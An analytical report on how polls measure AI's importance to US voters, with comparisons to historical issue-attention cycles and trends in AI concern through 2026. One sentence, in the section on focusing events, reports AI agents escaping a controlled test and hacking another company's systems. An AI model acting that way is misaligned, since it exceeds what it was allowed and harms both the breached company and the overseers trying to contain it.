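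Wlezien's objection, that Gallup's question mixes how important an issue is with how badly it is going, is harder to answer. A voter might rate AI 8 out of 10 for importance but only 2 for how badly things are going, because the disasters she fears haven't happened. She might rate prices 6 and 7. If her answer depends on the product of the two scores, which is 16 for AI and 42 for prices, she will tell Gallup that the cost of living is the country's most important problem, even though she thinks AI is the more important issue.

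The objection matters more for AI than for most issues because so much of the concern is about the future. A person who expects advanced AI to escape human control in ten years has no obvious reason to call it the biggest problem "today". Gallup's figure could stay near 1% while people came to care much more about AI, and then jump after one serious accident. The jump would partly reflect that AI was going worse than before, and it might disappear once the accident seemed under control.

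The same reasoning suggests that AI might rise on Gallup's list if an improving economy left room for other worries, but there is little sign of this so far. Between November 2025 and September 2026, the share naming any economic problem ranged from 25% in February to 38% in August, and technology never rose above 1%. When economic worries eased in February, mentions of immigration doubled from 10% to 20%. The word "today" in Gallup's question doesn't fully explain AI's low ranking either, because few people mentioned AI when AP-NORC asked for up to five issues to work on in the year ahead.

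### Choosing one issue from a list

People may leave AI out of their answers to an open question simply because it doesn't occur to them. A list that includes AI avoids this problem, but almost no voters choose it first. In Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters chose AI as the biggest issue facing the country, and in July 2% did. Including second choices, the share was 3% in April and 4% in July.

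The result was the same after the election. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reported on a poll by Cygnal, a Republican research firm. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

Polls in which voters pick their top issue from a list can miss concern about AI, because a voter who ranks AI third counts the same as one who has never thought about it. Established political issues also scored low on Puck's list. In July, 4% of voters put AI first or second, compared with 2% each for abortion, gun rights and education, and 6% for the environment.

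Despite the low figure, when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, people put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, offered one explanation at the same event. He said the voters he heard from felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing. Anger of that kind could affect how someone votes even if they never choose "artificial intelligence" from a list of issues.

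### Ranking and rating

AI ranked similarly on Blue Rose Research's list of issues (29th out of 39) and Pew Research Center's (11th out of 16). It was ahead of about a quarter of the issues on the longer list and just under a third on the shorter one. A rank depends heavily on which other issues are listed, and on whether the pollster treats, say, prices, wages and housing as one issue or three. It also doesn't show how far apart the issues are. In Pew's poll, AI was one point behind gun policy and one point ahead of the size of government, so a slightly different sample could have moved it a place or two either way.

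The finding that AI had risen more than any other issue is the best evidence here that it was becoming more important to voters. It needs some caution, because an issue near the bottom has more room to climb than the economy does, and because Blue Rose Research advises Democrats on messages about AI and so has an interest in the subject's importance.

Pew's voters rated 16 issues one at a time, so they could call any number of them very important. The percentages for the 16 issues add up to 823, which means that the average voter called about eight of them very important. AI's 44% was somewhat below the average of 51% per issue.

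This makes "very important" a weaker statement than it sounds. In Wlezien's voting model, someone who divided all the weight equally among eight very important issues would give each 0.125. Ruth, the imaginary voter who wants safety tests, would have to give AI a weight of about 0.21 for it to change her vote, so she could truthfully tell Pew that AI was very important and still vote for the candidate who opposes safety testing.

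Supporters of the two parties differ on how much AI matters, but less than they do on many issues. Among people backing Democratic candidates, 54% called AI very important, which put it ninth, one point above immigration. Among people backing Republicans, 34% did, which put it twelfth. The gap between the two groups was 20 points on AI, compared with 51 points on the environment.

Ratings are even higher when polls ask about AI alone. Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 40% of registered voters in a May Fox News poll thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% thought it very urgent. Because the question didn't compare AI with other issues, that 77% doesn't show whether voters would want Congress to spend a month on AI if it meant a month less on health care.

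Mentioning AI can also raise concern by itself. Blue Rose Research found that 52% of people were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year, but 56% were concerned about this happening "because of artificial intelligence". Losing a job to AI can't be more likely than losing a job for any reason, so some people were probably reacting to the words "artificial intelligence" more than to the chance of being unemployed.

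### What Congress should do first

In October, AP-NORC asked about priorities for the next Congress, not about votes. About four in ten registered voters wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority. That was similar to the 36% who said the same about investigating the Trump administration, according to Outlook India's *Trump Agenda Trails Cost Of Living And Iran War In Voters’ Priorities*, and not far below the 47% for reducing the budget deficit. Only 18% made supporting the president's agenda a high priority.

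A month earlier, about eight in ten adults had told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. The October figure was about half that because the questions differed, not because support fell. Calling something one of Congress's "highest" priorities means ranking it above other things, while people can call any number of things very important. The October question was also about new laws, which are one way of keeping AI under human control. Hardly anyone opposes that goal, but a person who shares it may doubt that Congress would write good laws. The October figure is therefore the better guide to demand for legislation.

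It is still a fairly demanding test, and AI did much better on it than on any list that let people pick only one issue. Plausibly, a large minority want Congress to work on AI laws once it has done something about prices and the war. They would be pleased by a bill, but a question about priorities can't show whether they would punish anyone for not passing one.

### The exit poll

Exit pollsters interview people who have voted, which is an advantage over polls of registered voters, some of whom will stay home. In 2026, they interviewed thousands of people at polling places on Election Day and in the weeks before it. Voters said how big a factor each of several issues had been in their vote. The 56% for AI and data centers combines the 23% who called them crucial with the 33% who called them a major factor. These percentages may change slightly because the networks adjust them as officials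 count more votes.

The 56% figure for AI is well below those for government corruption and the cost of living, which about nine in ten voters in the same poll called major factors (CBS News, 2026). When almost everyone calls an issue a major factor, that answer doesn't show whether the issue decided their vote or was merely on their mind. "Crucial" is a more selective rating, and AI was well behind on it. Majorities of women, young voters and Latinos called the cost of living crucial, while 23% of all voters said the same of AI and data centers (CBS News, 2026). The exit pollsters also asked voters to pick the single most important issue from a list, and the economy came first, followed by the state of democracy.

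Another problem is that the item asks about both AI and data centers, which makes it what survey researchers call a double-barreled question. A voter whose electricity bill went up after a data center opened nearby could answer "crucial", and so could a voter who fears losing control of advanced AI and has never seen a data center. Nobody can tell from the results which concern a voter had in mind. News reports also describe the subject differently. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes it as "AI data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin, citing NBC's exit poll, give the same 23% and 33% as results about data centers alone.

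If people answered for whichever subject mattered more to them, AI or data centers, the share who found AI itself crucial could be anywhere from almost zero to the full 23%. For example, the total would be 23% if 20% found data centers crucial and another 3% found only AI crucial, or if those numbers were reversed. Data centers were prominent in several campaigns, including the Senate race in Ohio, so they probably accounted for more than a small part of the total.

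A split-sample experiment would have settled this easily by asking a random half of the voters to rate AI and the other half to rate data centers. Pew asked about AI as an issue and about data centers in separate questions, which is a good reason to prefer its 44% as a measure of concern about AI itself.

People also don't fully know why they voted as they did. A voter who had already chosen the Democrat because of prices, and then heard her attack data centers for two months, might sincerely call data centers a major factor. Leeper and Robison found that an issue's stated importance did little to predict votes, which is another reason to be cautious about voters' explanations here.

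### How 1%, 44% and 56% can all be true

Picture an electorate of 100 people.

- One of them cares more about AI than about anything else, and would name it to Gallup.
- Another 22 call AI and data centers crucial to their vote, but would name prices, corruption or immigration as the country's biggest problem. That makes 23 who tell an exit pollster "crucial".
- A further 21 think AI is very important to their vote, but only a major factor and not a crucial one. Pew's count is now 44.
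- Another 12 don't consider AI very important. They do object to a data center planned near their town, so they call the combined item a major factor, which brings the exit poll to 56.

The remaining voters give AI little weight on any of these measures. Nobody in this hypothetical electorate has contradicted themselves or changed their mind. Real voters won't divide this neatly, and the polls covered slightly different populations, from all adults to people who had voted.

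Several older issues also score very differently in Gallup's September figures and Pew's October figures, so AI isn't unusual in having such different scores.

| Issue | Named as the most important problem (Gallup) | "Very important" to the vote (Pew Research Center) |
|---|---|---|
| AI (Gallup: computers and technology) | 1% | 44% |
| Abortion | 1% | 46% |
| Guns | Under 0.5% | 45% |
| Environment and climate | 1% | 41% |
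| Crime | 1% | 52% |
| Education | 1% | 62% |
| Immigration | 10% | 59% |

Few politicians would ignore guns or abortion, despite their low scores in Gallup's polls. Both have issue publics, which are the main thing missing from all these measures. A national poll can show that 1% of people put an issue first, but not whether those people are organized or live in districts where they could make a difference. AI's scores are consistent with it becoming an issue like guns, or remaining one that many people care about but few act on.

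The measures suit different purposes. A candidate who wants votes that AI alone can win should look at the 1% or 2% who put it first, since almost everyone else ranks another issue higher. A candidate who is already campaigning on prices or corruption and wants to add another issue has more reason to look at Pew's 44%. For an advocate who wants to know whether AI is becoming more important to voters, the most useful measure is the same question repeated over time. Puck's change from 1% in April to 2% in July is too small to count as a trend.

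In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (May 2026), senior congressional staff chose the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November. 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6% chose AI and data centers, with almost no difference between the parties. That is close to what voters said in the pick-one polls. But only 5% of the staff chose voting rights and protecting democracy, and in the exit poll the state of democracy was voters' second most important issue.

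## Why does public attention to most issues fade, and what makes it last?

Public attention to a problem can jump within days of a disaster and fall back within months, while a bill in Congress may take two years and then lapse. A legislator who expects voters to lose interest can hold a hearing, promise action and wait. Waiting is riskier when an issue has durable salience, meaning that it still matters more to the public than it did before the event that drew attention to it, even after that event has left the news.

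The best-known account of why public attention fades is *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972). Downs argued that most major domestic problems in the United States go through an "issue-attention cycle", in which public interest rises and falls with little relation to whether the problem is getting better or worse.

### The five stages

1. In the pre-problem stage, experts or interest groups may be alarmed but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be when people become interested. Racism, poverty and malnutrition were Downs's examples.
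2. Then comes alarmed discovery, often after dramatic events such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967. People are frightened but also confident, because politicians promise a solution and most Americans assume that enough effort will fix the problem without changing how society works.
3. People gradually realize what a solution would cost. It would take money, and it would also take something away from people who benefit from the present arrangements. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, but millions of people want to keep driving.
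4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. By then the public has usually discovered some newer problem.
5. In the post-problem stage, interest returns only now and then. But the programs and agencies that the government created at the height of concern mostly survive. The Office of Economic Opportunity, set up for the War on Poverty, was still running after poverty had stopped being a central issue.

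Downs claimed that after a problem has been through the cycle, it still gets more attention, on average, than one the public has never discovered.

He also thought public attention to a problem was more likely to fade when most people did not suffer from it themselves, the arrangements that caused it benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and it was not, or was no longer, exciting. The riots held people's attention while television showed them every night, and interest in their causes dropped sharply when the coverage stopped.

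The economy lacks the first of these features, since nearly everyone pays rent and buys food. In AP-NORC's yearly open-ended question about government priorities, 76% of respondents named at least one economic issue in 2023, 75% in 2024 and 71% in 2025.

### What happened to the environment

Downs used the environment as his example because concern about it had just risen fast. In 1965, Gallup showed people a list of ten national problems and asked which three the government should give the most attention. Only 17% chose reducing air and water pollution, which put it ninth, according to Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern*, a review of polls from the late 1970s. In April 1970, just after the first Earth Day, 53% chose it and only crime ranked higher. Richard Nixon and Hubert Humphrey had barely mentioned the subject in the 1968 presidential campaign, according to The Wilson Quarterly.

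Interest then fell, at least on one measure. The pollster Louis Harris sometimes asked people to name the two or three biggest problems they wanted the president or Congress to deal with, and mentions of pollution dropped sharply after 1970. The energy crisis, inflation and unemployment had arrived, and the environment got little prominent news coverage after 1972 apart from the occasional oil spill.

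But when Harris asked directly about pollution, it found growing concern. The share of people who called air pollution a "very serious" problem rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in 1976, and for water pollution it rose from 40% to 67%. The cycle describes which problems people named unprompted, but not how serious they said pollution was when asked. AI shows the same kind of gap, with 1% in Gallup's open question and 44% in Pew's ratings.

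The public kept a general commitment to the environment but took little interest in policy details. Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment*, written when Congress was considering whether to renew the Superfund law on toxic waste sites, describes large majorities in every social group as committed to a healthy environment. Most of these people knew nothing of the arguments for and against the bill and left such questions to their representatives.

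Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, noted that Downs had relied on his own impressions. They tested his ideas by counting the times the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization between 1933 and 1982, and found 2,071. Nearly every policy area had one decade of especially heavy activity. In five areas, including defense, welfare and education, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it, as Downs would have expected. Housing, which they left out of that average, was an exception. They counted 16 changes in the seven years before its 1940s peak and 49 in the 32 years after, a lower yearly rate.

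They also compared these peaks with answers to Gallup's most-important-problem question in 12 policy areas. Public concern and agency activity peaked in the same decade in seven areas. In four others, including the environment, agency activity peaked a decade later. So the government may still be building agencies for a problem after the public has moved on.

### Why some disasters lead to laws

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland defines it as a rare event that does harm or suggests that greater harm could follow, and that affects a particular place or group of people. The public and policymakers also learn of it at about the same time, so officials and companies have little chance to prepare a response.

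*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it studied changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Such events can also mobilize interest groups, which then compete over how far the issue should spread. After an oil spill, for example, a shipping company might want to discuss one captain's mistakes, while environmental groups want to discuss the rules for all tankers.

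Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled its oil off Alaska in 1989, television viewers could see the damage. Public outrage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over a law on cleaning up oil spills. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. It left no visible damage, and both sides of the nuclear power debate had already taken firm positions.

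### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), argued that a policy usually stays much the same for years and then changes a great deal in a short time. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium. During the quiet years, a small group of specialists, typically from an agency, a congressional committee and the industry concerned, runs the policy. They share a favorable view of the subject, and outsiders take little interest.

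Nuclear power was one of their cases. Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated it. A study the commission began in 1964 found that the worst kind of accident at a large reactor could kill as many as 45,000 people. The commission sent Congress a short letter about the results instead of publishing them, according to *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research agency of Congress.

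An arrangement like this can collapse when critics take the subject to people outside the group, such as judges, state governments or other congressional committees. Their involvement attracts more news coverage, which draws in still more people. Another long period of stability then follows under new rules and agencies. Federal spending follows a similar pattern. Most programs' budgets change little from one year to the next, but very large changes are much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

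If Baumgartner and Jones are right, attention may not need to last long. A few months of intense interest can have effects for decades if a law passes or control of an agency changes in that time. Their theory is much less useful for predicting when a burst of attention will come.

### When government acts, people ask for less

Demand for action can also fall because the government has acted. Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka compare the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when the room is warm enough. In their model,

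R = P* − P

P* is the amount of policy people want, P is the amount they have, and R is their demand for more.

Suppose voters want AI safety rules with a strictness of 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the present rules are at 2. Their demand for more regulation is the difference, 5. If a new law raises the strictness to 5, demand falls to 2, although voters want the same strictness as before. If legislators raise it to 8, demand becomes −1, and pollsters will find that people want less regulation.

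American opinion on defense is the classic example. Around 1980, many people wanted the government to spend more on the military. The Reagan administration did so, and within a few years far fewer people wanted a further increase. Opinion on environmental spending moved less. In 1977, after several years of rapid growth in spending on pollution control, Resources reported that 47% of Americans still thought the government was spending too little. The share who thought it was spending too much had risen only from 7% to 11% since 1973.

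The model works only if people notice what the government has done, and most laws get little attention. R measures the direction of opinion, so it doesn't show how much weight people give the issue. The model is still a reason to read polls taken after a law has passed carefully, because a drop in support for "more regulation" may come from people who are satisfied with the new law and could object strongly if a later Congress repealed it.

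Politicians sometimes pass a moderate law to reduce demand for a stricter one. In 1976, California's legislature restricted new nuclear plants to head off a tougher ballot measure, and voters rejected that measure a few months later. The law may have satisfied some voters. But Office of Technology Assessment records show that all seven state measures to restrict nuclear power failed that year, so the California measure might have lost anyway.

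### Abortion before and after a Supreme Court decision

In 2020, 2% of Americans named abortion when AP-NORC asked an open question about which problems the government should work on. In June 2022, the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. In December 2024, 16% named abortion or women's rights, but only 4% did in December 2025.

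The 12-point fall is much larger than the margin of error for the difference, which is about 3 points. Whether attention to abortion has returned to its old level is less clear, because the 2020 figure covers abortion alone, while the later ones include women's rights. The remaining two-point difference may come from the wider category.

Several things probably contributed to the fall. The December 2024 poll took place a month after a presidential election in which Kamala Harris had campaigned on abortion rights and ten states had voted on abortion measures. There was no such campaign a year later. Some states had also protected abortion rights by then, which in the thermostatic model would reduce demand for more action. Other issues may also have crowded abortion out, since people could name only five problems and mentions of health care rose from 33% to 41% over the same year. Mentions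 of the environment fell too, from 21% to 12%, as did mentions of foreign policy, from 35% to 25%. The poll doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed.

The fall also doesn't show that people cared less about which side won, because the question didn't measure what they thought about abortion or how strongly they felt. In October 2026, 46% of registered voters told Pew Research Center that abortion was very important to their vote for Congress. People's opinions had become latent again, and another court ruling or a proposed national ban could make them active.

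Voters were far from indifferent to abortion in 2020, despite the 2%. But most issues at 2% don't have the same potential to become major concerns. By 2020, national organizations had existed on both sides of the abortion debate for decades, and the two parties had taken opposite positions. When the ruling came, millions of people already knew what they thought of it and whom to blame.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

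On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident apparently harmed no one's health, but almost everyone in the country heard about it. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviewed more than forty polls from the months that followed. The most useful series came from Harris, which repeatedly asked whether people favored or opposed building more nuclear power plants in the United States.

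| Time of the Harris polls | Result |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | Supporters ahead by 26 points |
| Shortly after it | Supporters ahead by 1 point |
| August 1979 | Supporters ahead by 19 points |
| October and November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | Supporters ahead by 12 points |

Support recovered as the accident left the headlines. It dropped again in late October, when the Kemeny Commission, which President Carter had appointed to investigate the accident, published its report. By January, just over half of the original drop remained.

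These figures measure which side people took, not how much the issue mattered to them. Early polls did measure alarm, and 41% of Americans told ABC and Harris they were "deeply disturbed". But after the first few weeks, pollsters stopped asking how serious people thought the accident was, so nobody knows how quickly the alarm faded.

Public opinion changed fairly little after Three Mile Island, given how famous the accident was. People who already trusted nuclear power could say that the safety systems had worked, and people who feared it could say that only luck had prevented a catastrophe. The share of Americans who called nuclear plants "not so safe" was two points higher after the accident than in October 1978. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* describes a poll in which 23% wanted to close all nuclear plants and 60% disagreed. In October 1978, before the accident,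 people already opposed having a nuclear plant in their own community by 56% to 35%, and that had hardly changed the following spring.

Opposition to nuclear power later became much stronger. *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Rosa, 2001) describes the public as ambivalent after Three Mile Island and firmly opposed after Chernobyl in 1986. In March 1999, 60% of Americans opposed building more plants and 26% favored it. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, which draws on Rosa's data, dates the growth in opposition to the early 1980s. If that is right, much of the growth came before Chernobyl, and neither accident can fully explain it.

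Even this opposition eventually faded. Gallup (2019) found Americans split 49% to 49% on using nuclear energy, and the *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2025) found 72% in favor. Both surveys were about using nuclear energy, which is easier to support than building new plants, so their results aren't exactly comparable with the earlier series.

State governments and regulators did more than Congress in response to public concern about nuclear power. Voters in Oregon in 1980 and Massachusetts in 1982 approved limits on new reactors, after voters elsewhere had rejected similar limits in 1976. By 1984, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, laws and regulations in ten states kept utilities from getting a license for a new reactor until they met certain conditions, such as having a proven way to dispose of nuclear waste. Portland General Electric canceled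 a planned reactor in 1982, partly because of the Oregon vote. The federal regulator added safety requirements that made plants more expensive. Public concern wasn't the only reason for the industry's decline. Growth in electricity demand had slowed, and the last American reactor order of the twentieth century came in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident.

### What makes attention last

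Repeated personal experience is probably the most reliable way to sustain attention to an issue. People who pay rent every month don't need a journalist to remind them about housing costs. Many Americans in the 1970s could see or smell pollution, but very few ever experienced a nuclear accident directly. People are likely to stop paying attention to a danger they know only from the news when coverage shifts to other topics.

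New events can also revive public attention. The essay *Changing Homeland Security* argues that American interest in homeland security was close to Downs's final stage when bombers attacked London in 2005, and that the attacks returned it to the stage of alarmed discovery. It predicted that interest would fade again within months if there were no more attacks. An official report can also revive attention, as the Kemeny Commission's did.

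Organized groups matter most between events. Three months after Three Mile Island, the share of Americans who sympathized with the antinuclear movement had grown by only four percentage points. But critics of nuclear power joined campaigns for ballot measures, which gave people something to vote on long after the accident. Organized groups also keep staff who know the subject, remember what legislators promised, and can respond to the next accident within hours.

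When a party adopts an issue, its candidates have a reason to raise it at every election. Immigration is an example. In December 2025, 60% of Republicans named it as a priority, compared with 37% of Democrats. The environment was named by 22% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans. But when one party adopts an issue, the other party's supporters may come to see it as a rival's cause, which makes it harder to find 60 votes in the Senate.

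Laws and agencies keep an issue in the news by producing inspections, annual reports, lawsuits and arguments over budgets. They also give companies and campaigners something specific to fight about. A law can do this while also satisfying people who wanted action, which reduces demand for more, as the thermostatic model predicts. After the environmental laws of the 1970s, support for further spending fell somewhat, while far more people than before called pollution very serious.

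The environment had nearly all of these advantages, so its history can't show how much each one contributed. Abortion had some of the same advantages, including strong organizations, committed parties, and new laws and court cases every year, but it still fell from 16% to 4% in AP-NORC's polls. These conditions seem better at helping an issue regain public attention than at helping it keep that attention.

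### A test for durability

A simple way to test whether concern has lasted is to compare its level 6 and 12 months after a spike with its level before. If B is the level before, S the level at the spike and L the later level, the share of the change that remains is

(L − B) / (S − B)

Supporters of nuclear power saw their lead over opponents fall from 26 points to 1, then recover to 12 by January 1980. The share of the drop that remained after nine months was therefore (12 − 26) / (1 − 26) = 0.56, or 56%. The same calculation gives 28% for August and more than 100% for October and November, when opponents were ahead. A single poll at about six months could therefore have supported almost any conclusion, so it is better to average several polls.

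The comparison also needs some precautions.

- The pollster should ask the same question each time, with the same answers on offer and in the same place in the questionnaire.
- The level before the spike should be an average over the previous year, since one poll might happen to be unusually high or low.
- An open question should be paired with a rating question. In the 1970s, a test that used only open questions would have missed the growing concern about pollution.
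- Any new accident, report or election campaign during the year should be noted next to the results, because it may have restarted the clock.

The level at both 6 and 12 months should exceed the earlier level by more than sampling error. If about 40% of people rate an issue very important, the difference between two polls of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 4 points, or nearly 6 with typical weighting. On an open question with 1,200 people in each poll, a rise from 1% to 2% could be due to chance, but a rise from 1% to 3% probably would not be.

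Concern that passes the test at 12 months may still fade before the next election. Concern about abortion was well above its 2020 level two and a half years after the *Dobbs* decision, but it lost most of that gain in the following year. Choosing a baseline is also hard for an issue like AI, where alarming stories can arrive every few weeks. Each story may already have raised the baseline for the next one, so pollsters need a figure from before the whole series began.

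## Has concern about AI risk outlasted the headlines?

Unease about AI jumped in the United States in 2023 and has stayed high since. Fear that AI will end the human race faded in 2024 but had recovered by April 2026, five months before a researcher's resignation put human extinction back in the headlines. Polls since the resignation show little further change in how many people worry.

These findings come from questions that pollsters repeated in the same words. Such series are rare for AI, according to the research publication Our World in Data, and comparing different questions can create a false trend. For example, in January 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 6 in 10 registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too fast, and in September, AP-NORC found that 64% of adults thought its development was too fast. These results don't establish a rise, because the pollsters worded their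 questions differently and polled different groups.

### Two waves of warnings

The first wave of headlines came in 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, senior figures in the field signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee the same month. AI stayed in the news after that, but warnings of extinction became less prominent.

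The second wave began on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a post reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%, though he thought the risk from present models was low.

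Coxon was almost unknown before he resigned. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that researchers at nonprofits that had long warned of catastrophe quickly spread his statements. Some critics saw a coordinated attempt to win regulations that would favor the largest companies. Within days, the leaders of rival AI companies agreed that development should slow down. President Trump replied that the only guardrail the country needed was a "strong and smart" president.

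The resignation is an unusual focusing event because it harmed nobody. An accident earlier that summer fits the usual definition better. OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, but the news drew less attention than Coxon's post. With no physical damage to film, continued coverage depends on more people speaking out or something else going wrong.

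The best way to compare the two waves would be to count news stories or web searches by the same method for 2023 and 2026. The figures for September 2026 are rougher. According to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), Coxon's post had 104 million views after one day, but one person can account for several views, and many viewers may live outside the United States. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20 is more useful. In that poll, 69% of American adults said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* in The Straits Times. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but even a much lower figure would mean the story had reached far beyond people with a special interest in AI.

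### Concern since 2021

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) contains the longest regular series. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The main series on extinction began with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a survey of 20,810 adults on whether they were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), produced with Bentley University, tracks whether people think AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac asks about harm and good in people's day-to-day lives, and *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports its results up to March 2026.

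| Question | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, before September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | | | 46% in April, 43% in November | 36% in November and December | 37% in March, 43% in June | 45% in April |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | | | 40% | | 31% | 39% |
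| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | | | | | 44% in April | 55% in March |

Concern about AI has lasted in Pew's surveys. It averaged 37.5% in 2021 and 2022, then rose 14.5 points to 52% in 2023. About 93% of that rise remained in 2024, 86% in 2025 and all of it in 2026. But Pew's question measures concern, not salience, and the surveys can't separate the effect of the open letters on the 2023 rise from the effect of people seeing what ChatGPT could do.

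YouGov first asked the question just after the pause letter, so its series has no earlier figure. Concern then fell from 46% to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. That 10-point drop is well beyond the sampling error for this comparison, which is about 4 points. By April 2026 concern was back up to 45%. The share who were "very concerned" was 19% in April 2023, 18% that November and 18% in April 2026, so the most worried group was no larger after the recovery than at the start.

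A change in the question's position adds some uncertainty. In April 2023 it was the last of YouGov's three questions, but in April 2026 it followed 29 others about AI, on subjects such as deepfakes, surveillance and lost jobs. Those questions could have made people more worried.

Gallup's figure, like YouGov's, had fallen by 2025 and was back up by 2026. Semafor reported Gallup's 2026 result in July, so Coxon's later resignation can't have affected it. Pew's figure may have dipped by only two points partly because it compares concern with excitement. Someone who stops worrying about AI without becoming excited about it may still say they are more concerned than excited.

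Much of the recovery came in 2025. In YouGov (2025), the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in April 2026. Fox News found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points from two years earlier. Fox's two figures can't show whether worry dipped in between.

Not every poll series rose before September. In YouGov's polls, the share of workers worried about losing their job, hours or pay to AI stayed between 34% and 36% from July 2023 to April 2026. Still, most of the evidence suggests that worry about AI doesn't simply follow warnings in the news, because it fell somewhat after the first wave of warnings and then grew again without a second wave.

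### Young adults and work

The overall share of adults who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023, but it rose from 42% to 55% among those under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose even more, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Voters under 30 were also among the groups whose worry rose most in Fox's polls.

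Young adults worry about what AI will do to jobs, even though more of them say it has helped them than harmed them so far. In Fox's January 2026 poll, 45% of voters under 30 said AI had helped them personally, and 28% said it had harmed them. But the share of young adults who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States rose from 61% to 73% in two years.

It is less clear that people have become more afraid for their own jobs. That fear was flat in YouGov's polls. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of employed adults who were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete fell from 24% in 2023 to 21% in 2025, then rose to 30% in March 2026. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that in Gallup's polling, the share of workers who feared that technology in general would make their job obsolete rose 7 points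 in a year to 27%.

Some concern has come from people who previously had no view. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) asked people to choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve their lives and one about its risks to their quality of life. The share choosing the risks rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in January 2026, while the share choosing the benefits fell by about 9 points and the share answering "not sure" fell by about 7. Recently formed concern may be easier to reverse, but it may also be harder to ignore than the answers of people who had never thought about AI.

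### What changed in September 2026

The second wave could have made more people worry, made worried people give AI more weight, or simply made people hear more about it. Four questions have results from before and after the resignation.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 24–27 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 20 |
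| Fear of losing control of AI (Reuters/Ipsos) | About the same share, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 |
| Technology is the country's most important problem (Gallup) | 1%, August 2026 | 1%, September |

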